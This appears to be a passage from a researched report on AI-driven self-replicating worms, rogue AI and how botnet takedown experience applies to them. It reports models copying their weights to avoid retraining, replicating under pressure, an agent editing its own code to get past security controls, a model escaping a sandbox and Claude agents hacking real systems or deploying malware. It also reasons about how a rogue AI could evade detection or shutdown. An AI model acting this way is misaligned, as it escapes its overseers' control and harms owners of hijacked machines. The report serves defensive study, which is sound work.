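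Conficker, like other worms before AI, carried a fixed set of methods, so owners could keep it out by fixing a few known weaknesses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm they built that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine it finds.

Researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smaller devices. On average, the worm identified 31.3 security flaws, took over 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper gives 73.8 percent for the machines taken over, but that figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the share of detected flaws that led to a takeover.

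The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to 16, half the network. That is four doublings, averaging about 30 hours each. In 2017, WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. The AI worm is far slower, but fixing one flaw would not stop it. It used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

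Most of the machines didn't need to run the model. A copy of the worm on a weak device sent queries to a copy on a hijacked machine with a GPU, which sent back instructions. A camera cut off from every GPU machine would be as useless to the worm as a bot that has lost its control server. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that in this design "a camera becomes a thinking node in the attack network," but that overstates the camera's role, since the model runs on other machines.

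Guan and colleagues say that the worm has no single point of failure because copies that lose a GPU machine can switch to another. This is true only while the worm has another one to switch to. At the start of each run, machines outside the test network did the reasoning, standing in for computers the worm was assumed to have hijacked earlier, so the experiment began after the worm had found the scarcest kind of hardware.

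The worm also relied on a lot of human engineering. Its model was small enough to run on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, and models that small tend to forget what they have learned and repeat failed attacks. The researchers wrote software that kept notes for the model, divided the work into stages and supplied relevant technical guidance. They argue that small models already make good enough decisions and mainly lack information. If so, a rogue AI would have to bring similar software along or write its own.

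Writing it may be possible. The agent changed its own code several times to get around security controls inside the test network. The researchers therefore concluded that they could not trust anything within the agent's reach to contain it, and they enforced the network's isolation from outside the virtual machines.

Every machine in the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defense software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, so the experiment did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or avoid detection. They also withheld important design details to keep criminals from copying the worm, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop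 countermeasures quickly.

### Anthropic's television boxes

If GPUs are scarce, a worm might try to do without them. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested this idea in October 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes several separate experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

In one test, the researchers ran a model on television boxes of the kind that make up the Kimwolf and XCPE botnets. They bought 15 boxes for $55 each, with 4 GB of memory apiece, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Together, the boxes ran Gemma 4 26B, a model with 26 billion parameters, at 0.39 word fragments a second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 43 minutes and one of 20,000 takes about 14 hours.

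The boxes shared a local network, and the researchers set up the model themselves. If the boxes were in separate homes with a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, each fragment would take about 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

The researchers also estimated that a botnet as large as Kimwolf, with two million boxes in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100s, or five servers with eight GPUs each. This may be too high, because the estimate assumes 80,000 fragments a second in total, whereas 133,000 copies at the measured speed would produce only 52,000. A botnet that size would be very hard to switch off, but it would have tiny computing power by the AI industry's standards.

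In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, tried to install AI software on unfamiliar hardware and got a different small model running on eight of nine types of device. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), its success rate rose from about 45 percent to 84 percent as agents kept information from earlier attempts. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference. A worm could therefore get better at spreading without any change to its model, as long as its copies shared this kind of information.

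The test of spreading used GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But as in Palisade's tests of Claude, it installed a different model rather than itself, in this case the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The result therefore doesn't show that the new copies could have continued spreading without GLM-5.2.

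The devices also accepted commands through a maintenance connection that had no password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers therefore call the results an upper bound, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Spreading would be slow. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4 26B. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long infections last. Servers in the Vollgar mining campaign stayed infected for an estimated 89 hours on average. In that time, a copy using Qwen could prepare one to three new machines if every attempt worked, but a copy using Gemma might not finish any. Owners rarely remove infections from television boxes, so a copy using either model could have years to spread from one.

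Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026, if they kept improving at their past rate. Small models can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when they have to combine them. Saxton found an example of the kind of mistake a small model can make when he ran one with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer and gave it a list of three household devices it could control. It passed six of eight checks, but when he asked it to turn on a garage light that was not on the list, it issued the command anyway.

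A 1-billion-parameter model is much weaker than the ones Anthropic has in mind, but larger open-weight models are also improving. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could develop complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but a US government assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

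### What the researchers supplied

Every experiment gave the AI some help that it would not have on the open internet.

| Part of the task | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Researchers gave its address | Agent searched a network where every machine was vulnerable | Agent searched a closed network of eight devices |
| Breaking in | Agent exploited one easy flaw | Agent exploited planted flaws | Connection left open without a password |
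| Hardware for the new copy | Every target had a large enough GPU | A few GPU machines served the rest | Devices could run only a small model |
| Model installed | Its own, for Qwen; a weaker one, for Claude and GPT | Its own, where there was a GPU | A weaker one |
| Active defenses | None | None | None described; some security removed |

No single system achieved the strongest result in every row. The agent that handled the widest variety of machines relied on GPUs, and the experiment with the cheapest hardware made breaking in trivial. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a single model that finds poorly protected devices among millions of others, breaks in, runs on them and repeats the process.

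The gap is smaller for a criminal who wants to release an AI worm than for a rogue AI. He can write the supporting software, choose the targets and pay for the first GPU. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. A rogue AI would have to arrange all of this itself, probably while its developers were looking for it.

### Criminals who use AI to run botnets

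In the known criminal cases, people use AI for work that operators used to do themselves. One criminal used AI to move a live botnet's control servers in six minutes. In 2020, Microsoft took up to three hours to disable each new TrickBot server. An operator who can move in minutes could stay ahead of defenders working at that pace, at least until he runs out of servers or loses the domain names that lead to them.

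Anthropic (2026) reports that over six months it disrupted a series of cyber operations in which suspected state hackers, criminals seeking money and people with political motives used Claude. Anthropic describes the role of AI in such operations as changing "from assistant to orchestrator", meaning that the model increasingly directs the work instead of answering questions about it. But people still chose to start these operations, and Anthropic could cut off their access to Claude, which it could not do to someone running an open-weight model on hijacked machines.

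An AI agent reported in October 2026 comes closer to that possibility because it looks for exposed AI servers like those that PoeLLM's operator hijacks for mining. Ordinary thieves also value such servers for their computing power and stored passwords, so searching for them is not evidence that an agent is trying to copy itself.

### Whether models try to spread on their own

The AI Security Institute has not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues, even though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

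Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues summarize, Claude 3 Opus read training documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without the documents. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under pressure to keep a service running. Both experiments made copying easy and gave the model an obvious motive, so they show what can trigger the behavior but not how often it would occur in normal use.

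In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

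Tom's Hardware reports that the model had noticed signs that the internet connection was real and had written that publishing such a package was "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a test after all, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. In another incident, Claude could not reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 real targets as possible alternatives.

Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned because the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. People had assigned the models these hacking exercises, so the incidents are better evidence of carelessness about limits than of a drive to spread, though that difference may matter little to someone whose computer a model has broken into.

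Such incidents seem to be rare, but the published numbers don't give a reliable rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but many had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing four by 481 million would make the behavior look much rarer than it is.

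Anthropic called the incidents a failure of containment, because the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Android Authority contrasts them with a case in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. A rogue AI would need to be able to escape in this way if its developer had configured the environment correctly.

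The closest case to unprompted self-replication comes from another Anthropic experiment. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. Each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language, so none could finish without undoing the others' work. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another.

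Anthropic had deliberately set up the conflict to imitate behavior it said it had already seen in real use. The software that spread was malware, not copies of Claude, so the agents did not need to find hardware that could run a large model. But their assignment was an ordinary programming job, which suggests that a model could start using self-replicating software without having a goal of preserving itself.

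## What botnet takedowns imply for a rogue AI

The operators of Emotet and Qakbot were people who wanted money and feared prison. If a rogue AI spread over hijacked machines, the operator would be software, so some of the tools that worked against botnets would be much less effective.

### The kind of system in question

Policy researchers have begun to use the term *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent* for an AI system that can run a whole hacking campaign without human supervision. To qualify, a system must be able to run an operation that ten experienced hackers could carry out over several months with up to $1 million, roughly what a gang like Conti could devote to one target. It must also set up its own servers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and change its methods when they stop working.

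An AI would become rogue if its operators lost control of it. This could happen if it pursued a goal they did not intend, an enemy took over its command channel, or many agents interacted in ways nobody foresaw.

Suppose such a system must complete, half the time, a task that takes a skilled person a month (about 192 working hours). In early 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about six and a half hours, according to METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend held, models would reach month-long tasks in late 2028. The same kind of estimate from the AI Security Institute's hacking tests gives mid-2030. Faster progress would make both dates earlier. But a system that succeeds half the time may still fail at a campaign in which one mistake alerts the victim.

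### The defenders' tools, one by one

| Tool | Against a rogue AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Works only on human helpers | Police can't jail software, but people may launch it, host it or buy hardware for it |
| Sanctions | Weak | Companies can refuse to deal with known helpers, but an AI can open accounts under new names |
| Seizing control servers | Depends on the design | Works if a few powerful machines direct the rest, but not if every copy can act alone |
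| Remote uninstall | Doubtful | Defenders need a channel through which the copies accept programs or orders |
| Patching | Works in part | An AI can switch to another security flaw, but each fix leaves it fewer targets |
| Cutting off money | Works against renting, hardly against hijacking | The victims pay to run hijacked machines |
| Detecting heavy computation | Works better than against most botnets | Running a capable model takes far more computing power than relaying traffic |

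Police rarely caught the most important botnet operators, so an AI's immunity to arrest may be less of an advantage than it seems. But criminals also quit because they become afraid or comfortable. Two booter operators gave up after the police seizures, and an AI would have no such reason to stop. With no personal expenses, an AI could also spend all its income on hardware, whereas YunHe Wang allegedly used his to buy a Ferrari and 21 properties.

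Whether seizing servers would stop a rogue AI depends largely on the model's size. An AI as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, running on three rented servers and hiding behind 100,000 home connections, would resemble 911 S5, and defenders could stop it by finding the three servers. Thousands of small models, each running on one GPU, would be more like a peer-to-peer botnet. The worm built by Guan and colleagues falls in between, because its copies on weak devices depended on the copies that had a GPU.

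Copies that can act alone could also do without the kind of update channel that police used to remove Emotet and Qakbot, but they would then have trouble learning from one another. In Anthropic's tests, a small model's success rate nearly doubled when agents kept information from earlier attempts.

If the copies do communicate, those that give one another orders must each hold a secret key to sign them. Defenders who capture one machine could take its key and pose as that copy. Criminal botnets avoid this problem because the criminal can keep the secret key on his own computer. His bots need only a public key, which lets them check an order but not sign one. The AI could give every copy a different key and stop trusting any copy that behaved oddly, much as Sality's bots rated their peers, but it would first have to notice the deception. Defenders might also send text designed to confuse the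 model or make it reveal other copies, though this is unproven.

Patching one flaw would not stop an adaptive worm, as the researchers who built one point out on their website, CleverHans. But a simple calculation shows how much it might still help. Suppose three flaws each occur on 10 percent of servers, independently of one another.

- A conventional worm that uses one of the flaws can infect 10 percent of the servers, and none after owners fix it.
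- An AI that can use all three can infect 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent.
- After owners fix one flaw, the AI can still infect 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

The fix therefore removes all of the conventional worm's targets but only 30 percent of the AI's. Defenders can do better by blocking a whole method of attack. Emotet's operators also adapted, trying several other kinds of attachment after Microsoft blocked macros, but their botnet still faded.

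Heavy computation gives defenders a clue they lacked with proxy botnets. In *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 forum post, the pseudonymous writer Derelict describes AI worms as "resource hogs" whose computing and network traffic should be easy to notice. But he doubts that this is enough to expose them, because a worm can work slowly and at quiet times of day.

But a copy that works slowly has to stay hidden for longer. Infections in the Vollgar mining campaign lasted an estimated 3.7 days on average. A copy that used a tenth of a machine's computing power would need 37 days to do the work that a copy at full power could do in that time. It also couldn't cut its memory use to match, since the model's weights must be in memory whenever it runs. An owner who needs the GPU for something else may find its memory full.

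### The dispute over autonomous replication

People who study AI risk disagree about how much a self-spreading AI would matter. They often call the ability *autonomous replication and adaptation*, meaning that an AI can acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to new obstacles. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that the danger was receiving too little attention and called for a nonproliferation treaty. He reasoned that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an AI can earn more than that, it can pay for a second copy, which can pay for a third. He expected the number of copies to level off, but thought those that hid well and resisted shutdown would outlast the others, making each generation harder to remove. If an AI could adapt fully, he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 percent.

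Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that such systems would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to shut them down. They would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies to stay relevant, with far less computing power. He was more worried about the millions of AI systems that people would deliberately put to work, some of them on sensitive tasks. He thought researchers had first used autonomous replication as a convenient measure of ability, and others had mistaken it for a major threat in its own right.

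In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that the more work rogue AIs did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought their crimes would be hard to prevent, but stopping them from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. Another participant disagreed on both points. Nobody keeps track of many of the world's GPUs, he wrote, and an AI could recruit people to buy them. If it split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, defenders might find it as hard to eliminate as an insurgency. But he did not expect rogue AIs to obtain even 5 percent of all GPUs, so the two disagreed more about whether rogue AIs could be completely eliminated than about how powerful they would become.

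Botnets offer mixed evidence on how quickly a rogue AI using hijacked machines would be detected. Raptor Train ran for more than four years and reached 260,000 devices, and 911 S5 allegedly infected millions of computers over eight years, so a botnet can be large without being discovered quickly. But both used very little of each device's capacity. Vollgar used its victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the victims removed most infections within two days. Part of the difference is that company administrators watch their servers more closely than families watch their routers. Still, how hard each machine works seems to matter more than how many machines there are, and a rogue AI would have to work its machines hard.

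Blocking purchases looks harder than the first participant assumed. The operator of 911 S5 leased 76 servers from American companies, and TrickBot's operators tried to add 59 servers within days of losing their old ones. These were ordinary servers, and GPUs are scarcer and more expensive. But another participant said he had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. That is one anecdote from 2024, and it doesn't show how many providers rent out GPUs without identity checks now.

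Segerie also argued that a rogue AI needs to survive in only one place to spread again. Conficker's surviving bots were useless to its author because he could not reach them, while a surviving copy of an AI can operate itself. If that copy doubled every 30 hours, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did early on, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten doublings, or twelve and a half days. But every machine on the worm's test network was vulnerable, and real defenders could study captured copies.

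How much the surviving copies could do depends on their hardware. By Anthropic's estimates, 1,000 copies of Gemma 4 26B on 15,000 television boxes would together do about a fifth of the work of one H100. These copies might achieve very little even if they were impossible to eradicate. A single copy of a capable model on a forgotten GPU server would be a more serious threat.

When debate about AI worms resumed in 2026, one forum contributor predicted that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 percent of the computing power used to run AI, because defenders would have better models and far more hardware, and owners of valuable GPUs would protect them. A reader who works in cybersecurity doubted that everyone would be protected. He estimated that two out of three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, though he admitted that he mostly meets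 companies that have already been attacked. Both may be right. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's fixes gains little from a defensive AI that finds new flaws, but hospitals own few of the GPUs that a large model needs, so their poor security affects how much damage a rogue AI could do more than it affects the AI's chances of growing.

### Hijacking or renting

A rogue AI with stolen money might do better to rent hardware than to hijack it. Hijacked machines are free, but most are weak, and their owners may reclaim them at any time. A rented GPU server is fast and dependable. Renting also removes defenders' best clue to a hijacking, unexplained heavy load, because nobody is surprised when a paying customer runs a server at full capacity.

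Renting hardware also costs money. A small model such as Qwen3.6-27B needs hardware that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 24 GPUs, which at $3 an hour each would cost about $630,000 a year. The $8.6 million that the Justice Department seized from Qakbot's operators in 2023 would have paid to run nearly 14 copies of a model that size for a year. Mining cryptocurrency on the rented machines would not cover the rent, so the AI would need a better source of income.

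Competition may make legal work a poor source of income for a rogue AI. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay on a future economy of AI agents, argues that any company could start a new AI worker for less than a lone AI would spend to keep itself running. Crime would be little better, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own AI agents. The argument is weaker for an AI on hijacked machines, which can charge less than its competitors because it pays nothing for computing power. A rogue AI that did find legal customers might be harder to catch. One reply in the forum thread *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* suggests that an AI could do freelance work or sell software, which would leave no crime victims to lead police to it.

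Every rental also leaves an account and a payment record, and the hosting company can switch the server off. Criminals face the same problem and usually combine the two methods, renting a few servers for important work and using hijacked home devices to hide where they are. A rogue AI might well do the same.

Some hosts might choose not to look closely at their customers. A criminal with a few GPU servers could rent them to rogue AIs for cryptocurrency. Three eight-GPU servers draw up to about 30 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply. This would again be a physical haven, but only for the machines, since their operator wouldn't need shelter himself. Like CyberBunker, it could lose everything in one raid, and police could arrest its owner.

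### RAND's three global responses

If ordinary methods failed, governments might consider extreme ones. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly. It assumed an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat, which is far beyond anything in the experiments so far.

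One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that could burn out electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the main target, large data centers, might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may have similar protection. The pulses would probably do more damage to the power grid, harming everyone who depends on it, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

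Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

- **Domain names.** Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of the organizations are American. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day. But an AI could use numerical addresses instead, as many botnets already do.
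- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

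An internet shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and defenders would have to hunt for its copies without the internet.

The third option is to fight the rogue AI with specialized AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. Clark (2026) similarly suggests in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467* that people may need to release AI agents that act like white blood cells. Rival cryptojacking gangs already fight over processors much like this, and the Smominru botnet even closed some of the security holes it had used to get in. The hunter could also run in well-equipped data centers, while its target would have to use whatever hardware it could find. But an AI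 that spreads by breaking into computers could itself escape control, and restrictions meant to prevent this might make it too weak to win. It would also enter innocent people's machines in countries where no court had authorized it.

Vermeer thinks specialized AI is more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on making plans with other countries in advance.

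Governments would first have to work out who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Identifying the attacker could take a long time if it used a botnet, as the GRU did when it hid behind malware that criminals had installed.

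### Which ordinary measures have evidence behind them

Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data center. Most of what defenders have learned from botnets concerns measures on that smaller scale.

The best-supported measure is to make machines harder to infect. Microsoft's change to Office did more lasting harm to Emotet than the removal of its bots. The equivalent for AI would be to ship programs such as Ray and Ollama, which often run on the hardware a rogue AI would want, with password protection and safe settings on by default. Some owners would still turn the protection off, and old installations would remain exposed.

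Companies that rent out GPUs could check who their customers are and respond quickly to reports of abuse. Microsoft's action against TrickBot shows the value and limits of this approach, since it disabled nearly all the botnet's servers, but the botnet recovered once the pressure eased. GPU providers may find it easier to keep up the pressure, because large GPU servers are rarer than ordinary ones. But identity checks would leave gaps in countries that did not require them.

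Defenders also do better when they attack every route at once, as they did with GameOver Zeus, but this takes technical and legal preparation. With Conficker's third version, they had less than three weeks to get registries around the world to cooperate. They would have even less time against an AI that could rebuild in days. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, along with faster analysis and sturdier infrastructure.

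The evidence for relying on owners to clean their machines is weaker. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that national clean-up programs had made Conficker disappear faster. Owners of GPU servers have more reason to act, because they pay for the electricity and lose the use of expensive chips. Warnings to them might therefore work better.

Botnets offer little guidance on protecting model weights, because malware is small and criminals can rewrite it. The weights of a leading closed model are much harder to replace, and an AI that can't copy them can't take its full abilities with it. Policy proposals for highly autonomous agents therefore include stronger security for weights, along with tests before release, built-in shutdown mechanisms and high-level approval for risky military or intelligence uses. Securing weights doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can already download,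 so for those defenders have to rely on protecting machines from being hijacked.
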